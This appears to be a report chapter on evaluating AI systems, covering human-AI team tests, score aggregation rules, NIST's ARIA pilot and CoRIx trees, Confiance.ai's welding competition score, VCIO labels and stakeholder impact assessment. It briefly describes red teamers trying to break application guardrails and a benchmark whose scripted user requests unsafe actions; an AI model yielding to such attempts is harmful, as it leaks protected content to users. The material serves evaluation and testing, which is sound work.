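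*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second tier, a benchmark of 101 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer through typed commands. In one version, the agent gets complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them, and sometimes asks for something unsafe, such as packaging sensitive files. Agents that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at accepting corrections or disclosing risks. Such a script can test whether an agent asks permission before a dangerous action, but not whether a tired operator would refuse permission. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue and bias, and would not substitute them for the third tier.

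They also accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need thorough standalone tests. A self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, and people monitor the fleet, but the car still has to drive safely by itself. A grid controller that acts within seconds would be similar, because nobody would have time to correct it.

Evaluators also need the AI's standalone results to judge whether the human contributes anything. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. With its help, the physicians reached 82.6%, which was better than they had done alone but worse than CORA. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year with a similar pattern. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination was not demonstrably better than the AI alone.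 Comparing only assisted and unassisted doctors would not have shown this. Kulveit and colleagues' proposal for a first team benchmark, in software engineering, includes people alone, AI alone and two forms of collaboration.

A team with lower average accuracy can still be worth having if the person catches the errors that do the most harm. Testing this requires both kinds of evaluation. Software can run through 30,000 scenarios to find rare and dangerous advice, which no operator could do, and a team test can then measure how often operators miss that advice. Multiplying the rate of dangerous advice by the rate at which operators miss it gives an estimate of how much gets through, as in the example of assistants A and B. The estimate may be too low, because operators in a test see mistakes every hour, while those on a real shift may go months without seeing one and stop looking.

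## How are test results, ratings and interviews combined into one judgement?

Evaluators can combine some results directly. For example, multiplying the rate of dangerous advice by the rate at which operators miss it gives the rate of dangerous advice that goes unnoticed. Most results are not related in this way. The grid company now has accuracy in per cent, recovery times in minutes, catch rates, usability scores and interview notes, and it has to choose between assistants A and B. Aggregation is the rule evaluators use to summarise several indicators in one score or verdict, and the choice of rule can affect the outcome as much as the test results do.

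### Putting indicators on one scale

Normalisation converts indicators to a common scale, usually from 0 to 1. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (2023), Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues use 0 when a quality is completely absent and 1 when the system fully satisfies the criterion. They wrote the paper for Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI in industry. Evaluators can place each attribute of trustworthiness on a scale, but the paper points out that nobody can, strictly speaking, measure trustworthiness itself, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with, as there is for length.

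The simplest conversion is a straight line between a value that scores 0 and a value that scores 1. For example, the company might score accuracy with a frozen sensor as 0 at 70% and 1 at 100%, and recovery time as 0 at 60 minutes and 1 for instant recovery. The share of wrong advice that operators catch needs no conversion.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a frozen sensor | 80%, scores 0.33 | 92%, scores 0.73 |
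| Recovery time | 2 minutes, scores 0.97 | 40 minutes, scores 0.33 |
| Wrong advice caught | 80%, scores 0.80 | 30%, scores 0.30 |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Lowest score | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A scores much higher than B when the three indicators have equal weights. If the company gives accuracy a weight of 60% and the other two indicators 20% each, B scores higher, at 0.57 to A's 0.55.

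The endpoints of the scale also affect the result. If a score of 0 means 0% accuracy instead of 70%, A's accuracy score rises to 0.80 and B's to 0.92. With the same 60% weight on accuracy, A now wins by 0.83 to 0.68. The longer scale reduces the gap in accuracy scores from 0.40 to 0.12, which has much the same effect as reducing the weight on accuracy. A protocol must therefore include reasons for its endpoints as well as its weights, and the people who choose the weights need to know the endpoints.

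### Means, worst cases and thresholds

Taking the mean of the scores lets a strength offset a weakness. This is reasonable when the company would accept the trade, such as a slightly slower display for a clearer one, but not when fast recovery makes up for operators missing dangerous advice.

A worst-case rule takes the lowest score as the overall result, so nothing can offset a weakness. But it ignores the other scores, so A and B are almost tied at 0.33 and 0.30, even though A is far better on two of the three indicators.

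The company could instead set a minimum for each indicator, such as 85% accuracy with a frozen sensor, recovery within 15 minutes and 70% of wrong advice caught. A fails on accuracy and B fails on the other two, so neither passes, but the company learns what each vendor has to fix. However, a system at 84% fails and one at 86% passes, even if the difference is due to chance. With 200 test cases, the margin of error around 85% is about 5 percentage points. The protocol should specify whether the estimate has to reach the minimum or whether the whole margin of error has to lie above it.

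Weighted means also assume that the criteria don't interact. Mattioli and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest the Choquet integral, which weights combinations of criteria as well as single ones. For two criteria, it starts with the lower score and adds the gap between the scores multiplied by the higher-scoring criterion's individual weight. Suppose robustness and the catch rate each have a weight of 0.3 alone and 1 together. A system that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. An ordinary mean would give both systems 0.5.

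This suits a control room where each quality is of little use without the other. However, somebody has to choose a weight for every combination of criteria, which means 62 weights for six criteria. Few stakeholders could explain why one of those weights should be 0.35 and not 0.4.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried to combine very different kinds of evidence in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven generative AI applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, and NIST tested them in three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

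The scenarios were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether the application respected people's dietary needs, and represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Pathfinder was about travel, and represented the risk that an AI confidently states something false. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) planned to check after each round how well the scenarios approximate the real risks. This check is needed because an application that withholds a television plot might still reveal medical records.

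Each scenario had guardrails that specified what the application could share and what it had to withhold. An application violated them if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it couldn't get a good result by refusing to answer.

NIST tested at three levels. In model testing, a script sent the same prompts to each application, such as a request for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond a particular episode. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary task, such as planning a meal that suited their own diet. Testers used a single interface that hid which application they were talking to.

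The field testers then rated how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, and said whether they trusted the application. The red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded and how much effort the attacks took. Model testing had no user ratings because an engineer ran the scripts.

Seven annotators also made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025). In the 964 annotations that dealt with risk, they recorded a guardrail violation 185 times and no violation 445 times. They couldn't tell in 111 cases, and made no determination in the other 223 because of their answer to an earlier question. A smaller, calibrated set of answers has 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations make up 29% of the definite answers in the larger set and 18% in the calibrated one, so the procedure for settling doubtful cases could affect the results considerably.

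Schwartz and colleagues wanted annotators to discuss their disagreements and try to reach consensus. If they couldn't, NIST would keep the separate judgements instead of taking a majority vote. A vote could discard the better judgement, for example when two annotators disagree about a recipe because only one of them knows that a listed sauce contains nuts.

### Measurement trees

NIST combined the ratings and annotations in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is meant to show whether an application keeps working well in a variety of real settings. CoRIx produces a measurement tree, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines as a tree with the data at the bottom, where each point above, called a node, summarises the nodes directly below it by a stated rule. The whole tree, including the number at the top, is the result of the evaluation.

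In their simplest example, the same four data points (1, 3, 2 and 2) can produce an overall score of 1.67, 2 or 3, depending on how they are grouped and which rule combines them. If one node covers 1 and 3, another covers 2 and 2, and every rule is a mean, both nodes are 2 and so is the top node. If every rule is a maximum, the two nodes are 3 and 2, and the top node is 3. If every rule is a mean but the first node covers only the 1 and the second covers the other three points, the two nodes are 1 and 2.33, and the top node is 1.67.

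Evaluators can compare two trees only if both have the same structure and rules. One tree then ranks at or above another only if it is at least as good at every node. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this gives a partial ordering. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. But many pairs can't be ranked. For example, A has a better recovery time and catch rate, but B is more accurate with a frozen sensor, so neither ranks above the other. If an update to A matched B's accuracy with a frozen sensor and kept A's other scores the same, A would rank above B.

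Greenberg and colleagues suggest that partial ordering may discourage developers from optimising for a leaderboard. But the trees will rarely rank real systems, because with hundreds of answers at the bottom, each of two systems will almost certainly do better than the other on some of them. Readers can still rank systems by the number at the top if they ignore the rest of the tree.

### The published scores

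NIST published example trees for three applications, each on a different task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean greater risk that the application isn't valid and reliable. The last row below is a recalculation for comparison.

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
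| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Published top score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Top score if it were a mean | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns that comparing the columns isn't meaningful, because each covers a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. So the table can't show that Application A is better than Application C.

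Application B's scores show how the rules work. In field testing, the annotators' score of 3.58 and the users' score of 5.00 average to 4.29. The top score is the highest of 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. This is a worst-case rule, because high scores are bad. Schwartz and colleagues proposed taking the maximum in the design document, and Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the pilot did so. The rule also reproduces all three published top scores.

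A mean would have given Application B a score of 3.38 and hidden that its worst result came from ordinary use. Further down the tree, the field testers' scores for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction were all 5.00, but their scores were only 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. They apparently found the application safe but not very useful. It may have withheld harmless information to avoid spoilers, which would also violate the guardrails. The questionnaire asked people to explain some of their answers in their own words, and those explanations would be the best place to check whether this happened.

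The users' score of 5.00 is less alarming than it looks. If NIST converted the seven-point ratings to the ten-point scale linearly, 5.00 corresponds to a rating of 4, the midpoint. It is also the median of five scores (5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0) whose mean is 3.33. If the mean were used instead, field testing would score 3.46 and red teaming would have the highest score, 3.55. The choice between median and mean, made two levels below the overall score, therefore determines both that score and which test looks worst.

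CoRIx takes the highest score across testing levels, which prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad result at another, but it averages scores within each level, where this can still happen. In red teaming, annotators gave Application B 5.40 for guardrail violations, the risk that the scenario was about. Averaging this with eight other scores reduced it to 3.75, and averaging that with the users' ratings reduced it to 3.55. The red-teaming result then had no effect on the overall score, because the field-testing score was higher.

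Using the maximum at every level would be no better. Application B would score 7.42 because its answers contain unnecessary information, which is a nuisance but not a danger. Using the maximum makes sense only among indicators that evaluators have already judged serious.

The 7.42 is also suspicious because the equivalent scores for the other two applications are 7.41 and 7.42, and three different products are unlikely to have been equally wordy on three different tasks. The figures may be pooled or filled-in values. The whole pilot had only 65 annotations of content quality, and under Schwartz and colleagues' design, only dialogues with a guardrail violation went on to that stage. The scores would then describe only those dialogues, yet they have the same weight as scores that cover all the dialogues.

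Taking the highest of several uncertain scores also tends to overstate the risk. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 at all three levels, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores will then average about 3.85. Adding a fourth test could only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged, so developers would have a reason to avoid extra tests. NIST plans to work on measurement uncertainty and on weights for the indicators.

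NIST also chose which questions to use for validity and reliability after testing. It says that evaluators could choose them at the design stage in future. They should, because people who have seen the answers can, even unintentionally, choose questions that produce the result they expect.

Publishing the tree lets anyone check it for errors that nobody could find from the top score alone. A worked example in NIST's training slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, gives the average of two annotators' ratings, 4 and 3, as 4.5 instead of 3.5. Another slide gives the median of 3, 4 and 4 as 3 instead of 4. Correcting the median raises the top score from 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

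### NIST's later guidance

NIST has since moved towards helping organisations design their own evaluations. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation states its objectives and builds an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The draft was open for comment until 6 October.

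Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. Evaluators combine results mainly in the last stage, where they interpret them for decision-makers. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests and notes NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A vendor that knows the grid company weights accuracy at 60% will work on accuracy, whether or not the control room needs it most.

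In September 2026, NIST also published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation so that other organisations can plan their own.

### Confiance.ai's Trust-KPI

In a 2025 Confiance.ai competition on checking welds, entrants submitted AI components that classify a weld as good, defective or unknown from a photograph. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* explains how the organisers calculated a single score for each entry.

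Six attributes were each measured with several metrics, which were normalised and combined into one indicator per attribute, the Trust-KPI. The final score is a weighted mean of the six indicators.

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance on ordinary images | 0.30 |
| Robustness to blur, lighting, rotation and shifts | 0.25 |
| Detecting images unfit for a judgement | 0.20 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 0.15 |
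| Generalising to new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Coping with gradual changes in the data | 0.05 |

Before the last step, the organisers rescale each indicator so that improvements count most in the range they care about. In an invented example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.1 and a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.9, with straight lines connecting these points to each other and to the ends of the scale. Improving from 0.70 to 0.75 then adds 0.13, while improving from 0.50 to 0.55 adds less than 0.01. This acts as a soft threshold, because an entry below the critical range gets very little credit but doesn't fail outright.

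The performance indicator sensibly includes the cost of each kind of mistake, which plain accuracy leaves out. Passing a defective weld costs 3,000 and rejecting a good one costs 30, so a missed defect is 100 times as bad. But operational cost makes up only 40% of the performance indicator, which makes up 30% of the final score. Cost therefore directly determines just 12% of the final score, although it also affects some of the smaller indicators.

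A component that scored 0 on new types of weld and perfectly on everything else would get 95 out of 100. Under the protocol, a component with an error rate of about 1% should get roughly the same score. A factory about to introduce a new weld would want to know which of the two it was buying, but couldn't tell from the score alone.

The organisers checked their formula on imaginary entries whose ranking was obvious. A perfect component scored 100, one with 2.5–5% classification errors scored about 90, and one that always answered "unknown" scored about 10. This test takes little effort, and anyone designing a protocol with a composite score could use it. It can reveal gross mistakes in a formula, but it can't show whether the weights are right when two good entries have different strengths.

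The protocol's text and formula disagree on how to weight calibration, which is how well the component's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. The text gives calibration a weight of 0.8 on defective welds and 0.2 on good welds, but the formula reverses these weights. Depending on which is correct, defective welds count four times as much as good ones or a quarter as much.

According to the competition's *Terms & Conditions*, the score decided who won the first prize of €4,000. The organisers could adjust the formula until the second phase began, and only entries from that phase counted. This was the right arrangement because it let the organisers learn from a trial round without changing the rules once they knew who would benefit.

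Mattioli and colleagues had criticised the weighted mean two years earlier for ignoring interactions. In *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tried another alternative for robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. Tropical algebra replaces ordinary addition with taking a maximum or minimum, so an extreme score can determine the result. But competition entrants need a formula they can understand, which is a fair argument for the weighted mean.

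### The VCIO scheme

A German scheme called VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) gives several grades instead of combining them into one score. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) presented the model with a label that resembles the energy-efficiency label on household appliances. The German engineering association VDE later turned it into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.

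Values are at the top of the tree and observables, the things an assessor can check, are at the bottom. In an invented example, the value for a grid assistant is reliability and the criterion is behaviour with faulty data. The indicator is the question of how thoroughly the vendor has tested for sensor faults, and the observables are the possible answers, from "tested each type of fault and published the results" down to "no tests". The scheme lets assessors use documents and working practices as evidence without measuring them in minutes or percentages.

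Assessors combine the indicators into a result for each criterion, and the criteria into a result for each value. VDE (2022) describes a scale from A to G for qualities such as transparency, fairness and robustness. According to OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, each indicator has a range of levels and a weight, so the scheme isn't a yes-or-no checklist. Some indicators are called "anchors", which suggests that a single result can keep a grade high or low. Assessors can skip some other indicators.

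A buyer can then set a minimum for each value, such as B for reliability and D for transparency. Keeping the ratings separate preserves much more information than the welding score does. But the letters are only rankings, like the scores in failure mode analysis, so averaging them can mislead in the same way. They are also less like fridge energy labels than the comparison suggests, because an energy label summarises electricity use, a physical quantity that means the same in every kitchen, while a B for reliability depends on which indicators somebody chose and how much they matter to the buyer.

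### Using interviews and observations

Many organisations already know a lot about how their staff use AI, but *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that they lack structured ways to turn this knowledge into evidence for a decision. Interview notes can easily end up as a few lively quotations, chosen because they support the table of scores beside them.

To make the interviews usable, researchers transcribe them and label each passage with a code, such as "checks the sensor readings" or "trusts the explanation". They define each code and give examples. Two people code the same passages separately, compare their work and revise the definitions where they disagree. The researchers then group related codes into themes and look for passages that contradict each theme.

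Evaluators can measure how well the coders agree. Suppose each coder applies the code "trusts the explanation" to 20 of 100 passages, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 68 by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Kappa measures only how consistently the passages were coded, not how good the assistant is. Evaluators also should not treat the number of people who mention a problem as its frequency, because others may have had the same problem without mentioning it.

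Triangulation means examining the same question with several methods. Agreement is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. A usability questionnaire and an interview might both suggest that operators like assistant B only because people are polite in both. If operators say they don't check B's advice, observers see that nobody opens the page of sensor readings, and the catch rate is low, it would be hard to attribute all three results to the same flaw.

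A joint display puts the different kinds of evidence side by side, with a column for the conclusions drawn from them. The following example for assistant B is invented.

| Question | Test result | Interviews and observation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do operators notice wrong advice? | They catch 3 of 10 mistakes | Operators say the explanation saves them from checking, and nobody opens the sensor page | The findings agree. Put the readings beside the advice and test again |
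| Is the display easy to use? | Usability score of 82 | Operators like the layout, but two keep a handwritten list of substation codes | The score misses a problem. Show substations by name |
| Can operators manage without it? | All six handover drills passed | Night staff say that drills are always announced and always on day shifts | The findings conflict. Run an unannounced drill at night |

None of the interview findings has been converted into a number. A measurement tree can also include them directly, because a summary can be a piece of text or a graph, according to NIST's slides. However, the proof that trees can be partially ordered requires every summary to have an order, and a paragraph has none. An evaluation that includes text can therefore describe a system, but someone has to judge whether that system is better than another.

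Interviews are also hard to compare between workplaces. *CIRCLE* (2026) notes that participatory methods give rich but often fragmented local insights. It proposes that evaluators start with stakeholders' priorities, turn these into defined constructs, and coordinate all methods around them. If staff in every control room answer the same question, such as what operators do when they doubt the advice, researchers can compare the answers even when staff describe very different habits.

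### When the evidence conflicts

Averaging a bad interview finding with a good score would hide the disagreement between them, which is the most useful part of the evidence. Evaluators should first check whether both findings are about the same version of the system, the same people and the same conditions, and then whether the methods measured different things. For example, operators may enjoy a tool that makes them less careful. If two explanations are still possible, a further test may distinguish between them.

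The ARIA pilot produced a conflict like this. Annotators gave Application C a risk score of 6.30 in model testing, while field testers gave it only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may perform poorly on isolated prompts from a script, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

Annotators also judged the field-testing conversations, so the published scores help to choose between these explanations. On the five questions they answered at both levels, their scores average 6.30 for the scripted conversations and 2.84 for the real ones. Most of the gap therefore comes from the conversations themselves, not from users overlooking problems. The script is a plausible cause, because one of its prompts, a question about whether the ingredients should have included cheese, makes sense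 only as a reply to an earlier recipe. Greenberg and colleagues caution that the high scores come from small samples, so the next step would be to rewrite the script and run it again.

When no further test is possible before the decision, the evaluators should report both findings and say which one they relied on and why. Just as one successful red-team attack proves a failure possible, one operator's credible account of B recommending a line that was under repair should be enough to delay B's introduction, even if ten other operators have never seen this happen.

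### Does a decision need a single score?

There are strong reasons not to combine the results into a single score. In an early draft plan, NIST doubted that anyone could develop one meaningful metric for AI, because there are so many applications, settings and properties. Schwartz and colleagues designed CoRIx as a tree partly so that strengths in one area couldn't hide weaknesses in an unrelated one. *AI Assessment in Practice*, a paper about a certification scheme, identifies combining different kinds of risk as one of the main obstacles to assessing AI. Weights can also make a value judgement look like a calculation. B's win over A, by 0.57 to 0.55, reflects the company's decision that accuracy matters three times as much as whether operators catch mistakes, but the managers who see the result may never learn this.

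Results need to be combined because somebody has to decide whether the grid company installs an assistant or whether a certifier grants a certificate. If the evaluators present forty indicators and no conclusion, managers will combine them anyway, probably by giving the most weight to whichever result they remember. A published formula at least lets others object to it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* and Marks both call for evaluations to provide evidence that supports decisions, which unconnected results don't do.

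Instead of a score, a verdict can be a sentence or two on what the evaluation proved and the conditions under which the verdict holds. Marks would ask what an evaluation proved before asking whether the system passed. The company can set minimum thresholds for the qualities it won't trade away, then use a weighted mean to rank the systems that pass, where the remaining differences are matters of preference. It should fix both rules before it sees the results, then vary the weights to see whether the ranking changes. With the three indicators and the original endpoints, A stays ahead of B until accuracy's weight reaches about 59%, with the other two indicators weighted equally.

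Under the thresholds above, however, the company would judge that neither assistant is ready, so it wouldn't need the ranking yet. It can test A again once A handles frozen sensors better. B needs to recover faster and to have a display that helps operators notice when B is wrong.

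## How are effects on stakeholders and communities assessed?

The grid company has so far tested its assistants and the operators who use them. Its three indicators don't measure how the assistants affect households, hospitals and businesses on different parts of the network. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system affects, how, and what the organisation will do about it. It matters even for systems that do well on average, because the average can improve while one group becomes worse off.

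### An assessment step by step

A hypothetical railway wants an AI assistant to recommend which train should go first when two delayed trains need the same track. A dispatcher makes the final decision. The railway carries 60,000 passengers a day in Central, a city region, 30,000 in Coast, and 10,000 in Valley, a rural region.

The assessors first describe what the assistant recommends, how often, on which lines, who can overrule it, and how dispatchers make these decisions today. They should also write down the assistant's objective, which here is to minimise the total delay of all passengers. Recommendations that meet this objective can still delay the same passengers repeatedly. Suppose a Valley train with 60 passengers meets a Central train with 500 at a junction. Holding the Valley train for five minutes adds 300 passenger-minutes of delay, while holding the Central train for one minute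 adds 500. The assistant will recommend holding the Valley train every time this happens.

Next, the assessors list everyone affected, including people who never use the system. They can do this by tracing the effects of a single decision. Holding a Valley train delays the people on board and those waiting further down the line. It also affects the clinic whose patients arrive late, the childminder who has to stay on, and residents beside the loop where the train waits with its engine running. The list should also include dispatchers, since passengers will blame them for the assistant's advice.

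The assessors then list benefits as well as harms for each group. Central passengers get home sooner and dispatchers have less to calculate. A measure that protects Valley might reduce both benefits.

Severity and likelihood need to be judged separately for each group, because a single rating for all passengers would hide differences between them. A missed connection delays a Central passenger by ten minutes if trains run every ten minutes, but delays a Valley passenger by an hour if they run hourly. De Santis and Esposito's template in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems* has three levels for severity (low, medium or high) and three for likelihood (unlikely, possible or likely), with fields for whether the harm is reversible and whether harms accumulate. The railway might rate missed connections as low severity and possible for Central passengers, but high severity and likely for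 Valley passengers.

The assessors then propose measures, each with a person responsible and a date. The railway could limit how often the assistant holds Valley trains, make the last connecting train wait, or pay for taxis. It could also decide not to introduce the assistant. Finally, the railway publishes the assessment and sets the conditions for a review, such as a new timetable, a changed objective or a new software version.

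### Indicators that reveal who bears the delay

The table shows invented results for the railway before the assistant, with it, and with it under a limit on holding Valley trains.

| Indicator | Before | With the assistant | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay, all passengers | 6.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Average delay, Central | 6.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
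| Average delay, Coast | 5.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Average delay, Valley | 9.0 minutes | 14.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Valley's share of all delay | 15% | 28% | 19% |
| Missed connections, all passengers | 1.10% | 1.05% | 0.82% |
| Missed connections, Valley | 2.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% |

The average delay falls by a minute overall but rises by five minutes in Valley, which has a tenth of the passengers and now more than a quarter of the total delay. A report with only the overall average would make the assistant look like a success. The overall rate of missed connections is just as misleading, because it hardly changes while the number in Valley triples from 200 to 600 a day.

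The limit reduces the improvement in average delay by 0.2 minutes but removes four of the five extra minutes in Valley. Without the limit, passengers in Central and Coast save 150,000 minutes a day and those in Valley lose 50,000, a net saving of 100,000. With the limit, the net saving is 80,000. Whether that is a good trade is a judgement about fairness that can't be calculated from these figures. The railway can at least set a threshold in advance, such as that no region's average delay may rise by more than two minutes. The assistant meets that threshold only with the limit.

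Regional averages can hide differences too. The delays in Valley may mostly affect evening passengers, or wheelchair users who have booked help at a station for a fixed time. If only twenty such passengers travel each day, a week of data will be too noisy, so the railway will need several months of records or some interviews.

It should also track how many people travel. If a thousand Valley passengers give up and drive, the statistics no longer include their delays, and the service may look better because the passengers it served worst have left.

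Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024), written for the UK government, has separate sections on establishing a baseline, measuring whether impacts differ between groups, and measuring public attitudes.

### How to hear from the people affected

The railway could calculate every figure in the table without speaking to a passenger, but it would miss harms that its records don't contain. For example, an interview might reveal that a kidney patient in Valley now takes a train two hours early to avoid missing dialysis, a journey the railway records as punctual.

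In a workshop, passengers and dispatchers can compare options using the same timetable. Dispatchers may explain why a rule that seems fair would block a junction, and passengers may point out a connection that a whole village depends on. Confident speakers can dominate, so it is often better for organisers to meet some groups separately first.

A citizen panel or citizens' jury is a cross-section of the public that hears evidence over several days and makes recommendations. It suits trade-offs such as the one between Central and Valley, but a panel of 20 that mirrored the railway's passengers would have only two members from Valley. The organisers should either recruit more members from Valley or hear from people there separately.

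Complaint channels continue to work after the launch, when the panel has finished. The railway should count complaints by region per 10,000 journeys, because raw totals ignore the number of journeys and would make Central look worst. Complaints may fall because there are fewer problems or because people stop complaining when nobody answers.

In participatory indicator design, the people affected help choose what to measure. The railway might record delay at the end of each line, while Valley residents care whether they reach the junction in time for the last bus. The two measures may rank the options differently. Residents are more likely to accept a result if they chose the measure, though the railway still has to check that the measure reflects what they care about.

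*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK with 18 members each. Over five days, each jury considered four situations and chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. Jurors preferred accuracy in the two healthcare situations, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two. The UK's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, made attention to context one of the four principles in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

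Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a system that flagged welfare applications for investigation, was less encouraging. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in 2025. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, but went ahead with a pilot despite the council's opposition. An early version had wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The developers corrected for this, but in the pilot the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city abandoned the project because of these differences between groups.

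The jurors in the first case represented the general public and answered a general question early enough to influence guidance. The council represented people with much more at stake and judged a system the city had already invested in. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that organisers should consult people while rejecting the system is still a realistic option.

### Evaluation theory in 12 organisations

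People have evaluated schools, health programmes and development projects for decades, and some of their methods suit AI. *Beyond technical adequacy* (2025), a study in the journal *Evaluation*, examined 12 AI implementations in organisations that took part in a mentoring programme on responsible AI. The researchers interviewed 18 participants, observed 96 hours of mentoring sessions and collected data from institutional databases.

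They drew on three theories of evaluation. In developmental evaluation, evaluators revise the criteria as a system and people's understanding of it change. In realist evaluation, they study what works, for whom and in which circumstances, by connecting a context and a mechanism to an outcome. For the invented railway, the context is an hourly service, the mechanism is that small trains are repeatedly held, and the outcome is a lost hour. Empowerment evaluation builds the ability of the people concerned to do the evaluation themselves.

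Under the study's five principles, evaluators should accept several kinds of knowledge as evidence (epistemic pluralism), give affected people authority over the judgement (democratic authority), fit the evaluation to its setting (contextual responsiveness), follow effects over time (temporal sensitivity) and question their own assumptions (reflexive critique).

These principles are sensible, but the evidence for them is limited. The study had only 18 interviews for 12 implementations. Interviewees included project leaders, technical teams and organisational stakeholders, who can explain where technical measures fell short for their organisation but are less able to describe the effects on communities outside it. The mentoring programme was also both the setting of the study and part of the approach it examined, so testing the five principles in organisations outside the programme would be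 more convincing.

### Four instruments for impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, one of several ready-made procedures, is a voluntary international standard for assessing the impacts of AI systems. De Santis and Esposito describe four phases: identification, analysis, risk assessment, and mitigation and monitoring. An organisation judges the likelihood and severity of impacts in its own setting, rather than assigning the system to a fixed risk class, and documents the process throughout the system's life.

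Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system.

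| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Canada's questionnaire | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody, as the standard is voluntary | Federal departments | Nobody, as the method is not binding | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| What assessors score | Likelihood and severity in context | 65 risk and 41 mitigation questions, which give a level from I to IV | Scale, scope and probability of harm | No score, only a written account of risks to each group |
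| Whether affected people take part | Expected | Worth part of 10 points out of 77 | A separate stage, "as appropriate" | Optional |
| When to review | Throughout the life cycle | On a schedule and after changes | Regularly | When the user organisation considers something out of date |

HUDERIA has four parts. In the first, a context-based risk analysis, assessors collect information about the system and map its potential effects. According to DataGuidance, this includes an initial decision on whether AI is an appropriate solution. The assessors then sort systems by risk, which the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* explains limits the work for systems with little potential for harm. In the second part, they seek the views of people who may be affected. In the third, they examine the scale, scope and probability of each harm, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact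 Assessments* describes. In the fourth, they plan measures to address these harms. According to the OECD, public and private organisations can use the method and should repeat it as a system or its surroundings change.

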